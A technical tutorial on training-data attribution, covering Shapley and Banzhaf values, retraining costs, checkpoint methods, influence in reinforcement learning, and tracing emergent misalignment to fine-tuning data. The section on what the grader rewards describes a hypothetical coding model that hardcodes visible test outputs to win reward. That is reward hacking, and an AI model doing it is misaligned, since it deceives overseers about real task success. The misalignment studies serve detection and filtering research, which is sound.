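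The toy model from earlier sections has only five training targets, so we can compute its exact greedy accuracy after training on each of the 32 subsets. Its margin is the mean of the targets in the subset, and it answers correctly if the margin is positive. If the margin is zero or the subset is empty, it guesses and scores 0.5 on average. The table gives the effect of each target on greedy accuracy.

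| Training target | Leave-one-out | Included with p = 0.7 | Banzhaf (p = 0.5) | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | 0.955 | 0.875 | 0.833 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.014 | −0.063 | −0.125 |
| −0.5 (either one) | 0 | −0.045 | −0.125 | −0.167 |

All four measures rank the target at 2.0 first, whereas the influence function for accuracy scored every target at zero. Leave-one-out gives the other targets a score of zero because removing any one of them from the full set doesn't change the answer. The other measures give the negative targets negative scores because those targets do harm in subsets that lack the target at 2.0.

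The choice matters more when the data are redundant. Suppose ten documents state the same fact, and the model can learn it from any one of them. A document then matters only when the other nine are absent, which has probability $(1-p)^9$. Its leave-one-out effect is zero, its Banzhaf value is 0.002 and its Shapley value is 0.1, yet removing all ten documents together changes the score by 1. Anyone who wants to know where the model learned the fact should therefore group near-duplicates and treat each group as one item.

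### Accuracy as the utility

*Data Shapley* (2019) applies the Shapley value to training data, with any performance score as the utility. Its algorithm puts the data in a random order and adds one item at a time, training a model after each addition and recording how much the score changed. It repeats this for many orders and averages each item's changes. Once the score is close enough to the full dataset's, the algorithm skips the rest of that order and counts the remaining items' contributions as zero. Even with this shortcut, each order can require many training runs.

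Randomness in training can overwhelm the result. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) used a neural network's accuracy as the utility and valued 20 CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the training seeds. The average rank correlation between repetitions was 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Shapley values, so those rankings were almost entirely noise, but the correlation was 0.856 for Banzhaf values.

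Wang and Jia explain the difference through the weights. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on a single pair of training sets, so an error in either score carries over in full to the result. Shapley values give large weights to individual subsets that are very small or very large, while Banzhaf values weight every subset equally. They prove that equal weights allow the largest worst-case error in the scores before two items with clearly different values can swap ranks, though real seed noise may be much milder than the worst case.

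Banzhaf values also need fewer runs, because each item's value can be estimated from all the models, as the mean metric of those trained with the item minus the mean of those trained without it. By the identity above, this estimator works at any fixed inclusion probability $p$, although Wang and Jia present it as unique to the Banzhaf value among existing data values. It fails for Shapley values if $p$ varies from model to model, because models that contain a given item then tend to contain more of the other items too. Computing the difference separately at each $p$ and averaging the results avoids the problem.

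A more stable ranking isn't always more useful. When Wang and Jia mislabelled 10% of the training data and flagged the lowest-valued 10%, Banzhaf values were best at identifying the mislabelled items on only six of 13 datasets. On CIFAR-10, Banzhaf values had an F1 score of 0.22, compared with 0.15 for Shapley values and 0.09 for leave-one-out. Flagging items at random would score about 0.10. On a fraud-detection dataset, Shapley values scored 0.65 and Banzhaf values 0.47.

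### How many models it takes

Suppose we train $M$ models, half of them with a given item, and the metric varies between models with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Each half's average has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{M/2}$, so the difference has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt M$. For a true effect $\delta$ to equal $k$ standard errors, the number of models must be

$$M=\frac{4k^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

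The table assumes that accuracy varies by 1 percentage point between models.

| True effect on accuracy | Models for two standard errors | Models for five standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 | 100 |
| 0.1 points | 1,600 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 points | 160,000 | 1,000,000 |

Two standard errors is a reasonable threshold for a few items chosen in advance, although an effect with an expected size of exactly two standard errors will miss it about half the time. A search through a million examples needs a threshold of about five. The number of models required is lowest when half of them were trained on the item. If 16 models are enough in that case, 19 are needed when 70% were trained on the item, and 404 when 99% were.

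Most single examples have effects far below the last row. If 50,000 training images contributed equally to an accuracy of 90%, each would add 0.0018 points, and resolving that at two standard errors would take about five million models. Retraining is therefore practical only for whole sources, groups of related examples, and single examples with unusually large effects. Feldman and Zhang's results are of the last kind, with effects of at least 15 points on the score for one question. That score is much noisier than a benchmark average, with a standard deviation of up to 50 points, but effects of that size can be resolved at two standard errors with about 180 models and at five with about 1,100.

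The standard deviation in the formula includes the effects of everything else that varies between the models. Suppose we want to test 20 data sources, each with an additive effect of 1 point, and seed noise is also 1 point. If we remove one source at a time, we need eight runs without each source and eight with all the data, or 168 in total, to make each effect two standard errors. If we instead include each source at random in half of the runs, we can use every run to test all 20 sources. The other 19 sources then add to the noise and raise $\sigma$ to 2.4 points, so a plain difference of means takes about 92 runs. A regression on all 20 sources removes most of that extra noise and takes about 40.

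The random design measures a source's average effect when about half of the other sources are missing, which may differ from its effect on a model trained on the full dataset. A sensible compromise is to use the random runs to find the most important sources, then retrain on the full dataset without each of them, using several seeds per source.

### Learning which data to include

The inclusion-probability identity can also guide a search for good training data. Start with equal probabilities, train models on random subsets, and then raise the probabilities of items that improve the metric. Earlier work did this by policy gradient, multiplying each model's loss by

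$$\frac{m_i-\pi_i}{\pi_i(1-\pi_i)},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the current inclusion probability of item $i$. This is the same factor as in the second line of the derivation above.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Multi-Source Data Selection via Learnable Categorical Priors* that this factor has no upper limit. When an item with a probability of 1% enters a training set, the factor is 100, so one unusual run can distort the update. Subtracting a baseline from the loss would help, but the estimate for an item that appears in one run out of a hundred would still be based on very little data.

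Their method changes how the subsets are drawn. From each data source it makes a fixed number of random draws, $K$, so the subset never exceeds the budget for that source. The derivative with respect to the probability of drawing item $j$ then becomes

$$K\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(S'\cup\{j\})-\mathcal{L}(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is the training set without one of the source's draws and $\mathcal{L}(S)$ is the evaluation loss after training on $S$. The unbounded factor is gone. The two training sets differ by a single item, so variation in the rest of the data cancels. Seed noise doesn't cancel unless the two runs share their random choices. With independent seeds and 1 point of noise per run, a single difference has a standard deviation of 1.4 points however similar the data are.

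This difference would work with accuracy in place of the loss, but every update would need a separate training run for each candidate item. Cai and colleagues avoid those runs by assuming that the loss is a negative log-likelihood. Bayes' rule then lets them replace the change in evaluation loss with the difference between two models' losses on item $j$, where one model is trained on all the data and the other on $S'$. The number of runs per update then depends only on the number of sources. This replacement doesn't work for accuracy or judge scores, so the version with fewer runs optimises a surrogate for them.

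Cai and colleagues tested it on continual learning, where a model learns a series of tasks and keeps a few old examples to avoid forgetting. On a version of CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with room for 200 stored examples, average accuracy was 16.7%, compared with 13.0% for the earlier policy-gradient method and 15.5% for the best alternative. The selected subsets were useful, but the experiment didn't test the estimated effect of any single item.

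### Differences between checkpoints

Z0-Inf, a method from Meta, avoids both gradients and retraining by using checkpoints saved during a single training run. Kokhlikyan, Chaudhuri and Mahloujifar (2025), in *Z0-Inf*, start from the observation that the loss on an example changes from one checkpoint to the next, and that this change contains some information about the gradient. For checkpoint $\theta_i$ and a set $M_i$ of nearby checkpoints, they estimate the gradient for example $x$ as

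$$\bar g_i(x)=\frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{j\in M_i}\frac{\ell(\theta_j,x)-\ell(\theta_i,x)}{\|\theta_j-\theta_i\|^2}\,(\theta_j-\theta_i).$$

The algorithm computes this vector for the training example and for the test example, takes their dot product, and sums over all checkpoints. The distances and angles between checkpoints are the same for every example, so the algorithm computes them once. After that it needs only each example's loss at each checkpoint.

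With one neighbour per checkpoint, the score reduces to

$$\sum_i\frac{\Delta_i\ell(x_{\text{train}})\;\Delta_i\ell(x_{\text{test}})}{\|\Delta_i\theta\|^2},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change from checkpoint $i$ to its neighbour. Two examples get a high score if their losses rise and fall together. This may happen because one helps the model learn the other, but also because the model learned both from a third source at about the same time.

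Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared Z0-Inf's scores with subsample-and-retrain estimates from 100 models. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500) and on general instructions (Dolly). They also tested two gradient methods, TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over checkpoints, and LoGra, a compressed form of the influence function. For an example's influence on its own loss, Z0-Inf agreed with retraining better than either gradient method did, and it took about a tenth of the time and memory.

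The results were much weaker for the influence of training examples on test examples. Among the highest-ranked examples, Z0-Inf agreed with retraining better than both alternatives on MATH-500 and Dolly, but slightly worse than TracIn on GSM8K. Its LDS was 0.009 on GSM8K and 0.021 on CIFAR-10, and the other methods' scores were also close to zero.

This is partly because the retraining estimates are noisy. With 100 models, each trained on 70% of the data, the standard error is $0.22\sigma$, which is larger than most single examples' effects are likely to be. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also compared retraining estimates from two separate sets of 50 models and found that even these agreed poorly. We therefore can't tell from their experiments whether Z0-Inf ranks most pairs well or badly.

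Kokhlikyan and colleagues say the method applies even when the loss of interest isn't differentiable, and the formula does need only values. But all their experiments use the ordinary loss, not accuracy or another discrete metric. A single question's right-or-wrong score seldom changes between checkpoints. If it never changes, every training example gets a score of zero, as with the gradient of accuracy. If it changes once, between two consecutive checkpoints, the ranking depends only on which training losses happened to change between those two.

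Accuracy over a large benchmark, or the share of correct answers among many samples for one question, changes more often and would give the method more variation to use. But accuracy and most training losses improve together during training, so this shared trend could produce high attribution scores for almost every training example.

### Small models and data mixtures

When retraining the full-size model takes too much compute, researchers usually retrain something smaller. Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This completely failed to detect memorised examples and gave much worse influence estimates, because most of what the network had memorised was in its earlier layers, which had already been trained on every example.

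Another option is to train small models in full and learn a general rule from the results. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each. They then trained AirRep, a text encoder with 30 million parameters, to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss on a test example. AirRep's training ignores pairs of subsets with nearly equal losses, because noise could easily have reversed their order.

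Once trained, AirRep can score new data without retraining. On four instruction datasets excluded from its training, its average LDS was 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient method, and it encoded examples almost 100 times as fast. The training labels are outcomes of finished runs, so in principle they could be accuracies or judge scores. Sun and colleagues used the loss because it is available for every task and earlier work had found that it correlates with task metrics. If the labels were right-or-wrong scores on single questions, most pairs of subsets would tie and give the encoder no training signal.

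For pretraining data, the practical question is often how much of each source to use. One can train small models on different random mixtures and regress their benchmark scores on the sources' shares. Because the shares sum to 1, raising one means lowering another, so only differences between coefficients are meaningful. If $\beta_j$ and $\beta_k$ are the coefficients of sources $j$ and $k$, moving 10 percentage points of the mixture from $j$ to $k$ changes the predicted score by $0.1(\beta_k-\beta_j)$.

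This can be quite precise with few runs. With five sources, 64 runs, shares that vary by about 10 percentage points and 1 point of noise in accuracy, the standard error of that predicted change is about 0.16 points. A straight line is only reasonable over a limited range, because each addition of text from the same source usually helps less. Curved terms can capture this but need more runs.

The regression accepts any benchmark score, but scores from small models may be uninformative, as with the programming benchmarks in DataDecide. Replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer reintroduces a surrogate, this time because accuracy carries too little signal in small models. Training a few larger models on the most promising mixtures can show whether the predicted ranking holds for the metric itself.

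## Attributing reward when the model was itself trained on rewards

The methods so far assume a training set that exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the data as it goes. It samples answers to a prompt, a grader rewards them, an update makes the better answers more likely, and the updated model samples the next batch. The item to attribute can be a prompt, a single rollout or, in control tasks, a single action. (CUPID's robots learned by imitation, so their training data stayed fixed.)

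Removing a rollout changes the weights, which changes the rollouts the model generates from then on. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn that scores that ignore this second effect can have errors that may grow exponentially over the rounds of training. They avoid the problem by measuring influence only within a single round, whose rollouts already exist. Most of the methods below do the same.

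### The influence of one update

Let $J(\theta;x)$ be the expected reward on prompt $x$ and $g(x)=\nabla_\theta J(\theta;x)$ its policy gradient. An update on $x$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $\eta\,g(x)$. To first order, this changes the expected reward on a set $V$ of validation prompts by

$$\mathcal{I}(x)=\eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta;V)^\top g(x).$$

The estimate needs no inverse Hessian because it measures the effect of a single step rather than the shift to a new minimum. The score-function estimator computes both the prompt's gradient and the validation gradient from scored rollouts, with each prompt's mean reward as the baseline. A prompt's estimated influence is $\eta$ times the average, over its rollouts, of the centred reward multiplied by the rollout's similarity to the validation gradient.

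Suppose three prompts each have four rollouts, with the same four similarities to the validation gradient. Only the rewards differ.

| Rollout | Similarity to validation gradient | Reward, prompt A | Reward, prompt B | Reward, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Influence, divided by η** | | **0** | **0.75** | **−0.75** |

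Prompt A has no influence because every centred reward is zero, so its rollouts don't change the weights. The same would happen if all four rollouts had failed. Prompt C could be prompt B with a wrong answer key, and training on it lowers the validation reward.

The zero applies only to this update, because a prompt that the model always fails now may become informative once the model improves. Many training objectives also include a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which can change the weights even when all the rewards are equal.

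### CROPI: influence from old rollouts

Sampling is the slow part. In one setting with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, measured 320 seconds for a batch of rollouts and 36 seconds for the gradient computation. Their method, CROPI, samples rollouts from the base model $\pi_0$ once, before training, and reuses them to estimate each prompt's policy gradient for every later model:

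$$\hat g(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{1}{|y_k|}\sum_t \hat A_k\,\nabla_\theta\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{k,t}\mid x,y_{k,<t})}{\pi_0(y_{k,t}\mid x,y_{k,<t})}.$$

Here $y_k$ is one of the $K$ stored rollouts, and $\hat A_k$ is its centred reward divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The ratio corrects each token separately, which avoids the noise of importance weights for whole answers. This correction is biased, but the bias is tolerable while the trained model stays close to the base model. The formula's divisions by answer length and by the standard deviation both change the metric, as explained earlier.

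Zhu and colleagues compared these estimates with gradients from fresh rollouts on 50 problems after 200 training steps. The cosine similarity exceeded 0.6 for 40 of the problems. But when they used each kind of gradient to find the 10% of problems most similar to a given one, the two lists overlapped by only 28.8%. Selection depends on such rankings, so this is a weak result, although sampling noise may explain part of the mismatch.

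To store gradients over all parameters, CROPI keeps a random fraction of the coordinates and then applies a random projection. Dropping 90% of the coordinates first raised the share of nearest neighbours that the projection preserved from about 13%, close to chance, to nearly 80%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the projection amplifies rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic and that dropping coordinates filters them out.

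CROPI then ranks prompts by cosine similarity to the validation gradient, trains on the top 10% for 100 or 200 steps, and ranks all the prompts again. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, the two benchmarks that supplied the validation questions. The reported scores exclude those questions.

| Training data | Accuracy after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.24 |
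| Random 10%, redrawn in each phase | 68.04 |
| Top 10% by influence, chosen once | 68.70 |
| All data | 69.42 |
| CROPI | 70.26 |

Selecting the data only once did worse than training on all of it, so rankings from the starting model seem to go out of date. CROPI's lead over full-data training is only 0.84 points, and all of it comes from GSM8K. On MATH, CROPI scored slightly lower (59.17 against 59.54). Its gain in speed is larger, since full-data training took 2.66 times as many steps and about 2.2 times as long, counting the time CROPI spent on selection.

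Reusing old rollouts also means that if the base model's rollouts for a prompt all succeeded or all failed, the prompt's estimated gradient stays at zero however much the model improves. Zhu and colleagues filtered out such cases, which left only about 19,000 of the 47,000 problems. The discarded problems include ones that the base model never solved but a later model might solve half the time, which would be among the most useful for training.

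### GradAlign and InfOES: fresh rollouts

*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) ranks training problems by the cosine between their policy gradients and that of a small, trusted validation set. It samples new rollouts at every selection round, which adds about 65% to the computation. The paper proves that when rewards are simply right or wrong, dividing by their standard deviation doesn't change the expected direction of a single problem's gradient. It can change that direction when the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 3.

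The most informative experiment replaced the rewards of half the training problems with coin flips. Because a coin flip is unrelated to the answer, these problems have an expected gradient of zero and can rank high only through sampling noise. GradAlign selected a quarter of the problems, of which 17.8% were corrupted at the start and 29.9% by step 100. A rule that prefers problems with a success rate near 50% chose over 80% corrupted problems, because coin flips produce that rate. After training, average accuracy on held-out competition mathematics was 44.4% with GradAlign, 37.2% with random selection and 15.2% with the success-rate rule.

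The lead over random selection was smaller with web data that was uncorrupted but mostly uninformative, at 47.1% against 45.0%. Noise in the scores is probably one limit. When Yang and colleagues computed the similarities twice from separate sets of rollouts, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.30 with 32 rollouts per problem and 0.79 with 512. Most of their experiments used 16 rollouts per problem.

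*Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents InfOES, which scores the influence of individual rollouts instead of prompts. The reward comes from a model trained on human preferences, and eight validation prompts represent the goal, either harmlessness or helpfulness. In each round, InfOES discards the 15% of rollouts with the lowest influence. It reached the best reward of standard training in about 20% fewer steps, and with PPO it raised the average test reward of a 7-billion-parameter model from 3.65 to 3.83.

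One of the rollouts with the highest influence scores lists car parts worth stealing. Its reward was −4.375, but its influence on harmlessness was +0.50 because the update made such answers less likely. Training on a bad answer can therefore improve the model if the grader scores the answer correctly.

InfOES generates its validation answers greedily to reduce noise. The score-function estimator needs sampled answers, so using greedy ones makes the target a surrogate for expected reward. This surrogate measures how likely the model is to produce its current greedy answers, weighted by how good they appear to be.

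### RL-IF: effects over several rounds

A rollout's effect can change sign over time. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that some actions in a simulated moon landing looked harmful within one round but improved the policy several rounds later. RL-IF estimates the effect of removing one record, an action with its estimated advantage, from one minibatch and then continuing training, including the collection of new data.

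Let $\Delta$ be the resulting shift in the parameters. With $b$ records per minibatch and training loss $\ell$, removing record $z$ causes an initial shift of $\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(\theta,z)$. In later rounds, each step $j$ transforms the shift according to

$$\Delta_j=\Big(I-\frac{\eta}{b}H_j\Big)\Delta_{j-1}-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x\in D_j}\nabla\ell(\theta_{j-1},x)\,\big[\nabla\log P(x\mid\theta_0)^\top\Delta_0\big].$$

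$D_j$ is the minibatch, $H_j$ is the sum of its records' Hessians, and $P(x\mid\theta_0)$ is the probability of collecting record $x$. The subscript 0 marks the start of the round, when the policy collects its data. The first term also appears in attribution through ordinary training. The second accounts for the change in the collected data. Its bracket is the relative change in each record's probability when the policy shifts, so records that become more likely get more weight.

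The influence is the final shift multiplied by the gradient of a target, as before. The target is the log-probability of actions taken by a fixed reference policy, weighted by their advantages. Hu and colleagues used the policy at the start of the round as the reference. RL-IF uses the last policy in the period under study, with new rollouts from that policy. If the advantages are exact, the target's gradient at the last policy equals the gradient of expected return. In tests on two simulated walking tasks, using the last policy as the reference gave better final results than using the starting policy.

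Liu and colleagues divide training into windows of up to five rounds and end a window early if the average return falls. Windows of eight or ten rounds brought no further benefit. Their filtering method, RINSE, scores all the records in a window, restores the policy from the start of that window, and retrains it without the most harmful records. RINSE leaves out the term for changed data to save time.

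For RL-IF, Liu and colleagues train with a smooth penalty on the distance from the old policy instead of the usual PPO objective, which clips the ratio $\rho$ between the new and old probabilities of an action. With clipping, a tiny shift in the parameters can remove a record's gradient, and a first-order estimate can't predict that. For a good action and a clipping limit of 0.2, a record has its full gradient at $\rho=1.19$ and none at $\rho=1.21$. The RL-IF results therefore don't show how well the estimates work for a model trained with clipping.

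On six control and navigation benchmarks, RINSE needed an average of 42.8% fewer rollouts than standard training to reach the same performance. On two of the benchmarks, however, its extra computation made total training time 3% and 16% longer.

### What the grader rewards

All these scores explain reward, and a grader can reward things other than success at the task. Suppose a coding model solves 40% of its tasks, fails 40%, and on the other 20% writes a program that only prints the visible tests' expected outputs. Training rewards any program that passes the visible tests, but only real solutions pass the hidden tests. If the model has one score for each kind of answer, shared by all tasks, the one-step influences divided by $\eta$ are as follows.

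| Training rollout | Reward | Influence on training reward | Influence on hidden-test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | 1 | 0.070 | 0.090 |
| Prints the expected outputs | 1 | 0.038 | −0.038 |
| Fails | 0 | 0.134 | 0.106 |

Attribution to the training reward counts the cheating rollout as helpful, even though training on it lowers real accuracy. Attributing the held-out metric instead means scoring the validation rollouts with the hidden tests. The training rewards stay as they were, because they drove the update. The validation rollouts and their gradients can also stay the same, so the extra work is mainly a second round of scoring. Training rollouts that rank high for reward but low for the held-out metric are worth inspecting, because they may be exploiting the grader.

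A trusted validation set can expose occasional grading errors in training rollouts even when the same grader scores both. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to humiliate someone and the model advises kindness. The reward model scored this answer −1.02, and InfOES gave the rollout an influence of −0.53, correctly flagging it as harmful to train on. This works only if the validation rewards are mostly right. If the reward model gave all such answers low scores, the validation gradient would contain the same error and the rollout would look helpful to train on. GradAlign's coin flips also produce random errors, so they don't test whether it can detect a consistent bias.

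Some of the evidence doesn't rely on the grader used in training. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to be less toxic with one classifier as the reward, then measured its toxicity with another classifier on a different dataset. By that measure, RINSE was more than three times as fast as standard training. The gain therefore doesn't depend on quirks of the first classifier, though the two may share some errors. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) addresses a related problem by using attribution to filter out rollouts that reach the right answer through spurious reasoning, which a reward for the final answer can't detect.

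### Which claims retraining supports

To test their scores on the real metric, Hu and colleagues removed the records with negative influence within a single round, retrained from the same starting policy, and measured the return. The return improved consistently across environments and stages of training. This supports the sign of the scores for a large group of records, but it doesn't verify the size of any one record's effect.

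RL-IF has the most direct test over more than one round. Liu and colleagues removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records and retrained 32 times for each, collecting new rollouts with the changed policy. RL-IF's LDS was 0.19 on one walking task and 0.22 on the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. They predicted a validation loss, so these figures don't measure how well RL-IF predicts the return.

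The term for changed data made almost no difference on those two tasks, but it may matter elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues removed single records in a small grid-world game, the predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.69 with the term and 0.46 without it. The difference is uncertain because the second figure has a standard error of 0.16.

For InfOES, Gong and colleagues trained separate models on the quarter of rollouts with the highest influence, the quarter with the lowest, and a random quarter. The 7-billion-parameter model had a test reward of −2.21 before training. It reached −0.82 with the highest-influence quarter, −2.53 with the lowest and −1.29 with the random one. The ranking therefore separates useful groups of rollouts from harmful ones, at least as measured by reward. The evidence for CROPI and GradAlign is that training on the data they select gives better results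 than training on randomly selected data. Neither paper tests whether removing particular prompts changes accuracy as predicted.

A ranking may find the right data for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being traced. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause during reinforcement learning and tried to trace it. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, found the cause at 4.2 to 4.5 times the chance rate. On two of three seeds, this did at least as well as the best method that targeted the behaviour. CROPI and GradAlign use cosine similarity, which removes the effect of gradient size. InfOES uses plain inner products, so a ranking by gradient size would be a useful control for it.

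## Tracing judge-scored behaviour to fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning a language model on narrow harmful data, such as bad career advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and usually measure it with a model judge, whose scores have no usable gradient. In one such case, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used the judge's scores to rank the training data, then used the ranking to retrain models.

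### From judge scores to retrained models

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on three datasets of bad advice about cars, careers and education, using 5,900 examples from one dataset at a time. They asked it 44 questions, on subjects from boredom to a possible fentanyl overdose, and sampled ten completions for each. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, scored every completion from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned).

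The study built its query gradient by weighting each completion's gradient by its score, centred within each question, as in the Bergson recipe. It then compared the query gradient with each training example's gradient, using either EK-FAC or plain cosine similarity. An example counts as influential here if it pushes the model towards misaligned completions.

Their main results are for the misalignment rate, the share of completions that score below 3. The attribution uses the mean score as a surrogate for this rate. The surrogate seems close, because the results looked much the same when they used the mean score instead of the rate or moved the threshold slightly.

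For each filtering experiment, Paulo and colleagues removed part of the data and retrained 12 times, once for each combination of four initialisations and three data orders. The table gives the results for career advice. WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful prompts and responses.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% most influential | about 40% |
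| 20% least influential | almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

A single run per condition couldn't have established the five-point fall. With 440 completions per model, a rate of 45% has a standard error of up to 2.4 points from sampling alone, and the difference between two runs has a standard error of up to 3.4 points. Averaging 12 runs per condition reduces the standard error of the difference to about one point, not counting variation between seeds.

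Removing data also shortens training, but repeating the remaining examples to keep the number of steps constant made almost no difference. Rankings by training loss or length predicted little.

Paulo and colleagues also divided the data into tenths by estimated influence and trained on each tenth separately. The most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential gave a rate about 20 points below. The rates for the other tenths mostly followed the influence ranking.

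Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate by only five points because the data are highly redundant. Training on a random 5% of the examples made the model slightly more misaligned than training on the full dataset did, so removing 20% still leaves far more bad advice than it takes to misalign the model.

Part of the difference between examples may also come from how well they teach the narrow task. After training on the 20% least influential examples, the model gave bad advice within the training domain slightly under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% normally. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises the related concern that claims about which narrow data cause more misalignment often overlook simple training parameters such as the learning rate. Comparing models that have learned the narrow task equally well would help separate the two effects.

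### Harmful examples and influential examples

Every example in that experiment was bad advice, which made WildGuard's task difficult, so Paulo and colleagues repeated it with half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one.) Yet removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered misalignment slightly more than removing the 20% that WildGuard ranked highest.

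If every removed example is bad, 37.5% of the remaining data is bad advice. About 96% of EK-FAC's top 20% was bad advice, so removing it leaves 38.5% bad advice. The two methods therefore removed nearly the same number of bad examples, and the result depended on which ones they removed. Most of the difference in AUC comes from the middle of the ranking, which this test does not remove.

For their Alignment Forum post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then removed 6,000 examples chosen in various ways. This setup should favour a good classifier, which could remove nearly all the bad advice.

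| How they chose the examples to remove | Share of the bad advice removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Model judge reading each example | 97.3% | 0.00% |

Filtering the data with the judge eliminated the behaviour. EK-FAC's advantage over random removal was 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 from sampling alone. Ranking by activation differences removed slightly less of the bad advice than EK-FAC did but left half as much misalignment, so EK-FAC seems to have missed important examples. This conflicts with Paulo and colleagues' result, and the studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason. When bad data are easy to recognise, an influence method has to outperform a judge that reads them.

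Influence is most useful when all the data look equally bad, but it is hard to say what the influential examples have in common. In one of the most influential, the model tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random, while in one of the least influential it recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. Paulo and colleagues asked a judge to rate examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate. Choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence did.

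### Other models and held-out questions

Paulo and colleagues repeated the filtering on models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. In every model, removing the most influential 20% of examples left less misalignment than removing the least influential 20%. But the influence rankings differed between models. On car advice, most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6. On career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Rankings from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so noise explains only part of the difference between models.

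Filtering OLMo's data with another model's ranking usually had an effect in the right direction, but a smaller one than filtering with OLMo's own ranking. Rankings didn't clearly transfer better between models of the same family than between models of different families. Another model's ranking may be good enough for filtering, but it can't identify the examples that mattered most to a particular model.

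The main experiments used the same 44 questions to rank the data and to measure misalignment, so the ranking could have been specific to those questions. Building the query from only 22 of them gave very similar results on all 44, but that test still included the 22 used for the ranking.

A comparison between types of question is more convincing. Paulo and colleagues divided the questions into everyday interpersonal advice, persona and worldview, and safety and harm. A ranking built from one type predicted misalignment on its own type only slightly better than on the others. The ranking therefore captures something broader than the content of particular answers.

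A single misalignment rate can still combine several behaviours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that fine-tuned models with the same rate can have different mixes of misaligned behaviour, and it replaces the rate with separate measurements of eight behaviours. If the data that promote deception differ from the data that promote dangerous medical advice, one overall ranking of the training data would hide the difference.

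### A direction in place of the judge's score

Attribution can avoid the noise of judge-weighted gradients by targeting a smooth function of the model's activations, the vector of numbers that represents a text at each layer. A probe finds a direction $v$ in activation space that distinguishes texts showing a behaviour from texts that don't. The projection $f_v(x)=v^\top a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the activation vector for text $x$, is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so it can serve as a measurement function.

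Kowal and colleagues call this approach Concept Influence. Putting the projection into the influence function gives

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

They also show how much simpler methods follow from this formula by approximation. First, treat the Hessian as the identity. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to the parameters, the chain rule gives

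$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)\approx -v^\top J(x)J(z)^\top\nabla_a L(z).$$

Next, replace $J(x)J(z)^\top$ with the identity too, which leaves $-v^\top\nabla_a L(z)$. This measures whether fitting the training example would push its activation along $v$. Finally, estimate that push by the difference between the activation for the training response $y$ and the activation for the response $y'$ that the model would give anyway:

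$$v^\top\big[a(x_z,y)-a(x_z,y')\big],$$

where $x_z$ is the training prompt. This is the projection difference. Dropping the second term gives the vector filter, $v^\top a(x_z,y)$, which also gives high scores to examples that resemble what the model already does and so have little left to teach it.

The last two formulas contain no parameter gradients, so one can use them to rank data before any fine-tuning. Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 examples, excluding the time to prepare the Hessian.

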